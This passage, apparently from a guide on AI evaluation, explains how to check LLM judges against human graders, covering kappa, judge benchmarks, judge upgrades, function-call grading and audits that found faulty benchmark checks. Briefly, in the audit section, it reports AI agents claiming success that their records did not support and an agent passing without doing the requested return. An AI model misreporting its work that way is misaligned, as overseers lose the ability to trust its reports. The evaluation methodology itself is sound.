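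The alternative multiplies the difference in strength between two models by a number specific to each judge, which is close to zero if the judge's verdicts are nearly random. On Chatbot Arena data with ten judges, this raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996.

AA-Briefcase's headline rating combines the three kinds of check, with GPT-5.5 (medium) fixed at 1000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis converts the rating for its overall index by subtracting 500, dividing by 2000 and capping the result between 0 and 1, so Sonnet's 1811 becomes 0.656. AA-Briefcase counts for 15% of the index.

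Some of these choices are pure conventions, while others can change the ranking:

| Choice | What changing it would do |
|---|---|
| The factor of 400 in the Elo scale | Rescale every gap, with the same order and predicted win rates |
| The anchor model and its rating of 1000 | Move every rating up or down by the same amount |
| The range of 500 to 2500 for the index | Change how much a given gap counts in the index |
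| One judge per verdict instead of a vote | Change individual verdicts, and possibly the order of close models |
| The rules for synthetic matches and for combining the three checks | Possibly change the order, by giving more or less weight to the rubric |
| The estimates of judge quality | Widen or narrow the gaps, and possibly change the order once the checks are combined |

Ratings from different benchmarks aren't comparable because anchors are conventions. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, another test of office work, fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5's higher rating there (1866, compared with 1796 on AA-Briefcase) doesn't mean it is better at the GDPval tasks.

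## Checking the judge against human graders

Every win rate and rating depends on the judge's verdicts, so the team needs to know how often those verdicts are right. It can have people grade a sample of the same replies and compare their grades with the judge's. It also needs to measure how often the people agree with each other, because a judge that disagrees with one person on 15% of replies may disagree no more often than a second person would.

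### Collecting the human grades

The team's judge has graded 600 written replies, two for each of the 300 writing prompts. A check might go like this:

1. Pick 100 prompts at random and take both assistants' replies, which gives 200 replies.
2. Remove the assistants' names, shuffle the replies and hide the judge's verdicts.
3. Give three people the same requests, kitchen policy and questions that the judge gets.
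4. Have them grade 20 other replies for practice, discuss their disagreements and clarify any question that caused them. The judge's prompt needs the same changes.
5. Have each person grade all 200 replies alone.
6. Measure how far the three people agree with each other.
7. Compare the judge with each person, and with the majority verdict.

This takes 30 hours of grading at three minutes a reply. The replies should come from A and B, because a judge that catches a weak model's obvious mistakes may miss subtler ones.

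Graders can sometimes recognize a model even when its name is hidden. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare unlabeled pieces of professional work, with model names removed from the filenames. The experts may still have guessed some of the sources, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

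### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high even when a judge is useless. If people pass 80% of the replies, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 80% of the time without catching any bad replies.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

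Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each grader passes a reply. If each passes 80% of replies at random, both will pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both will fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68%.

Here are two possible results for the team's 200 replies:

| | Both graders pass 50% | Both graders pass 80% |
|---|---|---|
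| Judge and people both pass | 85 | 145 |
| Judge passes, people fail | 15 | 15 |
| Judge fails, people pass | 15 | 15 |
| Judge and people both fail | 85 | 25 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The judge makes 30 mistakes in both cases, but it passes 15 of 100 bad replies in the first and 15 of 40 in the second.

When a fault is rare, even kappa can look acceptable while the judge misses many of the cases. Suppose 10 of the 200 replies make an unsafe promise about nuts, and the judge flags six of them along with four harmless replies. Raw agreement on this question is 96% and kappa is 0.58, but the judge missed four of the ten unsafe replies. The team should look at the counts as well as the summary figures. If there are too few unsafe replies to learn from, it can write more and report the results on those separately.

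The team should also calculate agreement separately for A's replies and B's, because mistakes that fall mostly on one assistant can reverse the ranking.

Kappa has no universal pass mark, and the table shows why kappas from different sets of replies are hard to compare. It is most useful to compare the judge's kappa with the kappa between two people grading the same replies. If the people reach only 0.3 on "Is it polite enough to send to a guest?", the question is probably too vague, and a better judge won't fix it.

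### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks made of pairs of responses:

- **MT-Bench:** 2,391 comparisons, labelled with human experts' preferences.
- **JudgeBench:** 350 pairs, labelled for objective correctness, in areas such as mathematics and coding.
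- **RewardBench:** 2,981 pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response.

They switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so some judges might do better in normal use. The table shows kappa for six of the 21, with each judge's rank in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench raw agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
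| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 83.3% | 0.441 (12th) | 0.687 (6th) | 0.880 (3rd) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 (18th) | 0.289 (19th) | 0.616 (21st) |

Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, falling 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench (the paper's abstract says 14). Part of the reason is that all 21 judges have similar kappas on MT-Bench, from 0.376 to 0.511, so a small difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, the kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875. The benchmarks also test different skills, and a judge can be good at predicting which answer people prefer but bad at spotting which one is wrong. A team that picks its judge from a published ranking should therefore use a ranking based on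 the kind of grading it needs, and still run its own check.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. They reason that with three labels (A, B and tie), chance agreement is about one third, which would reduce 85% raw agreement to a kappa of about 0.48. But with those numbers, the kappa formula gives (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78.

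Ties are a more likely explanation. The raw agreement figure leaves out comparisons that the human grader called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose people choose A in 40 of 100 comparisons, choose B in 40, and call the other 20 ties. Suppose also that the judge never calls a tie, picks A and B equally often, and agrees with people on 68 of the 80 comparisons where they chose a winner.

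| | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 68 of 80 (85%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The 85% in the first column is 38 points above the 0.47 in the second, almost exactly the average gap in the study. The original MT-Bench results fit this too. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third.

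The advice to report kappa is sound, but most of the gap on MT-Bench probably comes from counting different comparisons. Comparing raw agreement across studies can mislead for the same reason. The best judge set-up in Soumik's *Judging the Judges* had raw agreement of only 71.0%, yet its kappa was 0.549, higher than any of the 21 judges reached on MT-Bench. When the team checks its judge's preferences on tone, it should calculate raw agreement and kappa on the same comparisons and report how it handled ties.

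### Can judges check single limits?

The team's judge mostly answers yes/no questions about individual requirements, and two benchmarks from 2026 test judges directly on this task. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions with about seven responses to each. It used existing code checks where possible, and 22 students marked the other requirements as followed or violated. Two students graded each response independently, and an inspector settled their disagreements.

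Kappa was 0.67 in this first round and 0.87 in a later round of cross-checking. The later round reviewed existing labels, so the first figure is probably the better guide to how much people agree when they label from scratch.

The benchmark also tests whether a judge can rank responses correctly. One response counts as better than another only if it follows every constraint the other follows and at least one more. For example, a reply about a nut allergy that meets every constraint ranks above one that omits the request for a phone call. If one reply is too long and another omits the request, the benchmark leaves the pair unranked.

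In the table, F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the judge finds most cases of that kind and is usually right when it reports one. The last column is the rank correlation between the grader's order and the correct order. The first row gives results for people who hadn't worked on the original labels.

| Grader | F1 for limits followed | F1 for limits violated | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
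| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

The judges were nearly as good as people at confirming that a response follows a limit, but the weaker ones missed many violations or reported false ones. They did best on limits about numbers and format, which the team checks with code anyway. They struggled most with style and with whether a response suits a described situation, so the team should check the judge's answers to its tone question especially carefully.

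Judges also ranked responses more accurately when they checked them against a list of constraints than when they compared whole responses. Gemini 3 Flash's rank correlation was 0.572 with the list and 0.513 without it, and GLM-4.6's was 0.422 with the list and 0.270 without it. This supports the team's choice to use separate questions. But responses from stronger models were harder to judge, so a judge that works well now may do worse as assistants improve.

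*MCJudgeBench* has 141 instructions containing 653 constraints, and human graders labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no" according to whether the response met it. In one example, a model had to write two sentences without the letter "e". It wrote "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The response has two sentences, as required, but it fails the letter constraint because "near", "lone" and "tree" all contain an "e".

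Of the 653 labels, 555 are "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time, and eight of the 11 judge set-ups tested did worse than always answering "yes".

The benchmark also reports macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels with equal weight. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 0.637, although it was right on only 82.8% of the limits. It was better at finding failures but made more mistakes on limits that the response had met. It is probably the better judge for a team that wants to catch bad replies.

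The "partial" label caused the most trouble. Judges marked partly met limits as "yes" more often than as "partial". This is a good reason for the team to write questions that can be answered with just "yes" or "no".

### When experts disagree

The responses in GDPval are whole pieces of professional work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and each comparison took an expert over an hour on average. OpenAI therefore trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. Its agreement with the experts was 65.7%, while the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%.

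Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automated grader's agreement with experts was 15.7 points above 50%, about three-quarters of the 20.8 points a second expert reached. It agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's more capable models. OpenAI still recommends human experts as the main way to grade the benchmark.

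A judge that stays close to the consensus can agree with human graders more than they agree with each other, because each person makes mistakes and has personal tastes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a study of judge upgrades, found this on a set of answers to technical questions, where the best judge's kappa was 0.620 and the human figure was 0.562. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, the best judge reached 0.753, below the human figure of 0.920.

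For a fair comparison, the team should compare the judge's agreement with a single human grader to the agreement between two human graders. The judge's agreement with the majority verdict will often be higher than its agreement with a single grader, because a majority vote removes some individual graders' mistakes.

Feng and colleagues object that human labels introduce human bias, so they test judges for consistency instead. Consistency is cheaper to measure, but a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. In the 21-judge study, Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias and ranked third from last on JudgeBench. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a similar case, in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

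An accurate judge can still be inconsistent. With reasoning switched on, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on *MCJudgeBench* rose from 82.2% to 84.8%, but the share of limits on which it changed its verdict at least once in five runs also rose, from 2.9% to 14.1%.

### Replacing the judge

If the team switches to a newer judge halfway through, a change in an assistant's score might come from the judge instead of the assistant. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether such upgrades make verdicts more accurate. It compared four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

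Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions on three sets of human-labelled pairs, only two showed a clear improvement after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before it, and the differences were at most 2.2 percentage points. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

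These results show that a newer or larger judge needs the same check against human graders as the old one. No judge was best on every dataset. The results cover only two model families, so they don't show that judge upgrades rarely help.

The team can keep its 200 human-graded replies to compare a new judge with the old one. Suppose the old judge matches the majority verdict on 170 of them and the new one on 176. The two judges will be right or wrong together on most replies, so only the replies where they differ help show which is more accurate. If only the old judge is right on nine replies and only the new one on 15, the new judge looks better. But two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least this uneven about 31% of the time. Yang and colleagues used this method, known as McNemar's test.

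If the team switches judges, it should regrade all of A's and B's replies with the new judge before comparing them. It should also change only one thing at a time. Scale AI changed the MCP-Atlas judge and the test conditions together, so the new judge alone may not explain the rise in Claude Opus 4.5's score.

Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, so a judge can change even if the team does nothing. The team should record the exact model version and prompt, and rerun the judge on the human-graded replies from time to time.

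Another common way to improve a judge is to ask it several times and take a vote, but this helps only if the votes don't share the same mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote and 48.2% with five. Mixing different models helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

### Published tools and guidance

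*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from RAND that creates test cases for a judge. The user supplies responses, the rubric and the judge. A language model rewrites the responses in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, and a person can accept, edit or reject each rewrite before the judge grades it. The software then counts how often the judge gives the expected verdict.

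One test rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric. For example, the team could change "call ahead" to "email us" in a good nut-allergy reply and check that the judge now answers "no" to the question about phoning. Other tests change the layout, wording or length without changing the meaning, or repeat the same question.

RAND tried the software on four judges and four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all of them. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of national security and public safety risks, the judges gave the expected verdict only 50% of the time, on average, for responses rewritten to reverse the verdict. Each judge graded about ten responses per test, so these results are rough.

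The software can also edit records of what an AI agent did. Claude Opus 4.5 missed the added violation in five of 16 records, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged four of 16 that should have passed. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records with added violations before the test could use them, so the human review is worth doing. These tests show whether a judge notices a known fault, but they don't replace grading by people, which can reveal faults that nobody thought to plant.

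Norman and colleagues propose a minimum check for any judge:

- Report kappa alongside raw agreement.
- Show each pair of responses in both orders.
- Repeat the grading at least three times.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
- If the judge is very consistent, make sure that it isn't just favouring one position.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google published similar guidance in October 2026. The guidance recommends measuring how much scores vary between runs, comparing the judge with human experts using a measure such as kappa, and using several judges, with each judge given a single criterion and at least two different models grading the same output.

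Disagreement between two judges is an easy way to find replies that a person should look at. When the judges agree, the grade may still be wrong, since different models often make the same mistakes. The team could have people grade every reply on which the judges disagree, but it should also have them grade a random sample of those on which the judges agree.

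## Checking the grading of function calls

The team uses code to decide whether bookings pass and a judge to check the messages to customers. It has compared the judge with human graders on the writing prompts, but those results may not apply to bookings. The code needs checking too, because a faulty check gives the same wrong result every time, so running it again won't reveal the error.

### Four measures and one swapped call

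*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,808 function-calling tasks, each with an easy, a medium and a hard wording. Five candidate models, from the small open model SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, wrote a complete list of calls for each task without running any of them. Six judges graded each list twice, once with the reference calls and once without. Code also graded the lists on four measures.

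Suppose the reference for a restaurant task is to search for a restaurant, book a table and then notify the guest. The model calls the right functions with the right arguments, but notifies the guest before booking the table.

| Measure | How the code calculates it | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | 1 − (wrong functions + missing functions) / functions in the reference, with a minimum of 0 | 1 − 0/3 = 1 |
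| Arguments | Average over the calls: 1 for the right argument names, 0.5 if there are extra names, 0 if a name is missing or the function isn't in the reference | 1 |
| Order | Positions where the function matches the reference / calls in the reference | 1/3 |
| Coverage | Reference functions that the model called / functions in the reference | 3/3 = 1 |

The judge scores each measure 0, 0.5 or 1. Its agreement with the code on a measure is 1 minus the difference between their scores, and its overall agreement is the average over the four measures. A judge that gave this list full marks would have an overall agreement of (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1) / 4, or 83.3%. If it gave 0.5 for order instead, its agreement would be 95.8%, the maximum here because the judge can't give 1/3.

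The low score for order seems fair, since the guest would get a confirmation before the table was booked. But the code gives the same score to a harmless swap. In one benchmark task, a customer asks whether a purchase looks unusual. One function checks the purchase time, another checks the amount, and a third combines the two results. Llama-3.3-70B called the first two in the opposite order, which makes no difference, and scored 1/3 for order. The judge QwQ-32B gave it full marks.

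None of the four measures covers argument values. The code would give full marks to a booking for 07:30 instead of 19:30, and the judges' instructions also tell them to ignore such errors. The benchmark therefore tests whether judges can assess the structure of a plan, which is only part of what the team needs.

### How much better than full marks for everyone?

A judge that gave every list full marks would agree with the code exactly as much as the candidates' own average score. That is a useful baseline, and the published results allow a comparison with it. These are averages over all five candidates and, in the first two rows, all six judges:

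| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with the reference | 88.9% | 80.9% |
| Judges without the reference | 90.5% | 78.6% |
| Full marks for everything | 88.9% | 75.5% |

Agreement fell as tasks got harder for every pair of judge and candidate, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast without the reference. Much of that fall probably occurred because the candidates made more mistakes on the hard tasks and the judges kept giving credit for those mistakes. Without the reference, the judges beat the baseline by only 1.6 points on easy tasks and 3.1 on hard ones.

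The results for hard tasks also differ by candidate:

| Candidate | Six judges, with reference | Six judges, without reference | Full marks for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 73.4–77.8% | 69.0–73.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7–84.1% | 75.9–79.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.1–84.7% | 81.1–81.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.2–87.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.6–81.4% | 78.4–81.2% | 72.9% |

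Without the reference, the six judges are within about four points of each other for every candidate, although they range from a 20-billion-parameter open model to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. All six fall within the 77–82% range that the paper's abstract gives for them on only two of the five candidates. On Llama-3.3-70B's lists, the judges do about as well as they would by giving everything full marks.

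One reason is the prompt, which tells the judge to give full marks unless it finds a clear violation. When Verma and colleagues changed the default score to 0.5, agreement on hard tasks rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B and 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, but by at most 1.0 for the other three candidates. They conclude that task difficulty is the main limit on agreement for capable candidates.

Reasoning and temperature had little effect on the judges' agreement. Turning QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off changed its agreement by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed agreement by at most 0.6 points for the two judges tested. Prompt format sometimes mattered much more. When Qwen3-32B graded Llama-3.3-70B, a prompt with a definition and scoring rules for each measure beat a looser one by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When QwQ-32B graded SmolLM3-3B,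 the more detailed prompt was 3.9 points better on easy tasks but slightly worse on hard ones.

Because the tasks are synthetic, each one could have a reference. Software generated them for 15 business fields. Each task offers 8 to 19 functions, and its reference uses two to five of them. Harder versions of a task have vaguer wording but keep the same reference. Three models checked 198 of the tasks, and all three agreed in only 77% of cases that the hard wording still called for the same functions. Some of the answers counted as mistakes on hard tasks may therefore be reasonable readings of a vague request.

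### When a reference makes the judge worse

Giving judges the reference raised agreement for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but lowered it for two of the strongest judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Averaged over the four open candidates, agreement fell by 3.9 points for Gemini and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. But on hard tasks from SmolLM3-3B, the reference raised Gemini's agreement from 70.8% to 73.4%.

Almost all of the loss was on the order measure, where Gemini's agreement fell from 80.4% to 64.2%. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges rely too heavily on the reference and mark down sequences that differ from it but work equally well. This explanation doesn't fit the result well, because the code marks down the same sequences, so a judge that was just as strict should usually agree with it more.

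Their case studies show the opposite error. In one, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature. The candidate never called the function for shelf life. When given the reference, Gemini gave full marks for order. Without it, Gemini gave 0.5, but for a fault other than the missing call.

A further test replaced the reference with one from an unrelated task. Gemini's agreement on Llama-3.3-70B's hard tasks was 78.9% with either the unrelated or the correct reference, and 84.6% with no reference, though the main results give 82.2% with the correct reference. If Gemini had been comparing the calls with the reference line by line, it should have marked nearly every call as wrong when the reference was unrelated. QwQ-32B seems to have ignored the unrelated reference, since its agreement was 84.6% with it and 84.4% with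 none.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of this, because the two published prompts differ in more than the reference. For example, only the prompt without a reference tells the judge to accept any function that could plausibly help. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the reference from the effect of the other instructions.

Judges can also rely on a reference too little. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) changed the reference answers to factual questions so that they contradicted what the judges knew. Even strong judges often disregarded the reference they had been told to use. The team's judge could do the same if a restaurant had changed its opening hours since the judge was trained. To check for this, the team should grade a sample with and without the reference and compare both sets of verdicts with people's.

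### Valid calls that the code rejects

Verma and colleagues also had people review the code's scores on 120 hard tasks. The reviewers accepted 92.7% of the 480 scores, but only 82.5% of the argument scores. In about 16 of the 21 disputed argument scores, the model had supplied an extra argument that the function allows but the reference doesn't contain. The optional `notes` argument in the team's booking function would cause the same dispute. Most disputes over tool choice involved an equivalent function or a reasonable extra call.

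The true error rate could be higher. Only one person reviewed each task, and that person saw the code's score before deciding whether to accept it, which makes agreement more likely.

The study recommends GPT-OSS-120B to teams that care most about agreement with people. It bases this on each judge's agreement, recalculated after replacing the 35 rejected scores. But changing 35 of 480 scores can't change a judge's agreement by more than 7.3 points, and the study reports drops of up to 10.2 points, so at least one of the figures behind the recommendation is probably wrong.

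### Four benchmarks checked by people

An audit from July 2026 compared the official verdicts of four benchmarks with those of three human experts. The experts reviewed the complete record of each attempt, including the calls, their results and the changes to the system, and settled any disagreements. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes a task.

| Benchmark | Official grader | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements with people | Share |
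|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail | Mainly code | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | Code | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All four | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

These rates are only a rough guide to the benchmarks as a whole. The experts reviewed all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks, but only about 9% of MCP-Atlas and 4% of BFCL. Each benchmark's attempts also came from a single candidate model, with Kimi-K2.6 used on τ²-Bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the rest. A stronger or weaker model would make different mistakes and might expose different faults in the grading.

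Of the 11 errors on τ²-Bench, eight were failures that should have been passes. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the assistant answered $708. It also made every expected change to the database. The code failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the flights the customer was cancelling. (The audit lists this among its retail tasks, though it is plainly about air travel.)

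The other three errors were passes that should have been failures. A customer asked to return two orders, and the assistant transferred the conversation to a staff member without returning anything. The expected database was the same as the original, and no other check required the return, so the assistant passed.

In one batch of 50 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the grading code marked 25 attempts as failed, 20 of them because the system's state didn't match the expected one. Some mismatches were real failures, such as a missing action. Others came from a difference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request, or from a test that stopped before the model could correct itself.

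The judges' errors included accepting claims of success that the record didn't support. In the software that the auditors used for LiveMCPBench's judge, a model wrote a new list of key points from the task text before each grading, even though lists written by people were available. For a request to find tomorrow's weather and save it to a file, one list might require the file to exist while the next requires only the forecast, so the same attempt could fail once and pass once. The default judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the benchmark's makers recommend.

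The auditors built their own 70-task benchmark, in which code checks the outcome and a judge grades only what code can't. The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 attempts by six models (95.5%), and the other 19 were all too strict. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the design would have fixed the other four benchmarks, because the auditors were testing their own design and used different tasks.

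### Errors that favour some models over others

Other audits have found similar faults in code checks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined nine benchmarks that test whether a model follows written rules. One task in WorkArena++ requires a gap of at most one hour between scheduled requests, but its grading code allowed 24 hours. In a task from TheAgentCompany, the assistant must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. A reply that gave the right total but the wrong answer about the budget got full credit.

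Some checks demand things that the task never mentioned. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found 28 tasks that needed repair in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, or about a third of the benchmark. In 57% of them, the instructions and the check didn't match. Another 43% had problems because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

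Such errors can distort a ranking because they often affect some models more than others. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original's scoring gave credit for some empty and malformed outputs. This raised the scores of small models, which produce more of them. Impossible tasks limited the scores of strong models that could otherwise have solved them.

Correcting a faulty check can change scores greatly. Xiao and Cai found that the grading code for 96 tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Fixing the code raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

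*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) regrades 4,320 recorded attempts at a benchmark whose database check turned out to be faulty. The researchers couldn't reproduce the attempts, so they could regrade them only because they had kept every call. They ran the calls again on a clean database and compared the final state with the correct one. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

### The same set-up, a different score

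The July audit also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% (55 to 73 of the 95 tasks) and averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two runs picked at random would differ by about six points on average.

That spread is surprisingly large. If each task had an independent 69.4% chance of success in every run, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and it would be smaller if some tasks were reliably easy or hard. Something such as an unavailable server may therefore have affected many tasks in the same run, although 23 runs are too few to be sure. Because the model made a new attempt each time, the audit can't show how much of the variation came from the judge.

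Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, separated the two sources of variation. Their benchmark has 258 tasks in which an assistant must read images and then make function calls. When they reran both the attempts and the judge three times, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. When they kept the attempts fixed and reran only the judge, the standard deviations were 1.0 and 0.8, respectively. The judge alone can apparently produce about as much variation as a full rerun, but both figures are far below LiveMCPBench's.

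The amount of variation also depends on the model and the tasks:

| Source | What ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) | Six set-ups, ten times each, on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified | Scores from single runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points |
| *AgentLens* (2026) | GLM-5.1, five times, on 32 coding scenarios | 16 scenarios passed the code checks in some runs and failed in others |
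| *cua-speedrun* (2026) | GPT-6 Astra, five times, on 50 computer-use tasks | 48 tasks got the same score every time |

Running a judge twice reveals only the errors that change between runs. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two runs of one judge disagreed with a person on 3.6% and 3.4% of decisions and with each other on 3.3%. If every decision was pass or fail, both runs must have made the same error on about 1.9% of decisions. More than half of each run's errors therefore also appeared in the other run, and only the comparison with a person could reveal them.

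### Combining code, a judge and people

The team's state check compares the bookings before and after each run:

```python
def booking_passes(before, after, expected):
    added = [b for b in after if b not in before]
    removed = [b for b in before if b not in after]
    fields = ("restaurant", "party_size", "time")
    return (not removed and len(added) == 1 and
            all(added[0][f] == expected[f] for f in fields))
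```

Each booking has its own ID, so a duplicate counts as a second booking. If the assistant alters another guest's booking, the old version counts as removed and the check fails. Notes don't affect the result.

**1. Test the check before using it.** *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deliberately damaged a database and confirmed that their code detected it. The team can do the same with a few cases whose verdicts it knows:

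| Case | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The right booking | Pass |
| The right booking with the note "Dinner" | Pass |
| A booking for 07:00 instead of 19:00 | Fail |
| The right booking, made twice | Fail |
| The right booking, with another guest's table cancelled | Fail |
| No booking, but a message that says "Your table is booked" | Fail |

2. **The team should save a full record of all 1,600 runs**: the messages, the calls, their results, and the bookings before and after. It should also mark runs that fail because of its own systems, as *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does when credit runs out or a test environment crashes, and then repeat them. It must apply the same rule to A and B. If the booking program rejects a call, that should count as the assistant's failure.

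**3. Code checks whether the booking is right.** For the 40 prompts that leave out the party size, the code checks that there is no new booking, and the judge checks that the assistant asked how many people are coming.

**4. The judge should get the full record and the final bookings.** It should answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether the customer got the requested booking and nothing else, and whether the message describes the booking correctly. The first question overlaps with the state check so that a disagreement shows where one of them may be wrong. A useful rule from Ma and colleagues' test is that the judge relies on the results of calls and the state of the database, but not on the assistant's claims about them.

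That judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 86 of 100 attempts (a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.78 between pairs of experts). It passed only two of the 56 attempts that the experts failed, but it failed 12 of the 44 that they passed. A judge is worth adding on this benchmark because about half of the attempts by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that ended close to the correct state still failed the judge, often because of wrong information or an unwanted side effect. Some of those attempts would also have failed an exact state check, since "close" allowed for a wrong field.

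**5. Have people review the disagreements and a random sample of the rest.** Suppose the 1,600 runs come out like this:

| | Judge passes the booking | Judge fails the booking |
|---|---|---|
| **State check passes** | 1,180 | 60 |
| **State check fails** | 40 | 320 |

People review all 100 disagreements, along with 100 of the 1,500 runs on which the code and the judge agree, to catch cases where both are wrong. At the July audit's pace of 11 minutes per run, that takes about 37 hours. If they find two errors among the 100 agreed runs, there may be about 30 among all 1,500, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

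**6. Fix the check and rescore both assistants.** Suppose 25 of the 40 runs in the bottom-left cell failed because the code treated "Trattoria Lucia" and "Trattoria Lucia." as different restaurants. The team should correct the comparison, repeat the tests from step 1 and apply the new check to all the saved runs. Correcting only the runs that people reviewed would be unfair if one assistant adds the full stop more often than the other.

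## Testing for the effects of order, length and formatting

Comparing a judge's grades with people's grades shows how often the judge makes mistakes, but not what causes them. A judge may favour a response because it appeared first, because it is longer or because it has bullet points. The team can test for each effect by changing only that feature and running the judge again.

### Showing each pair in both orders

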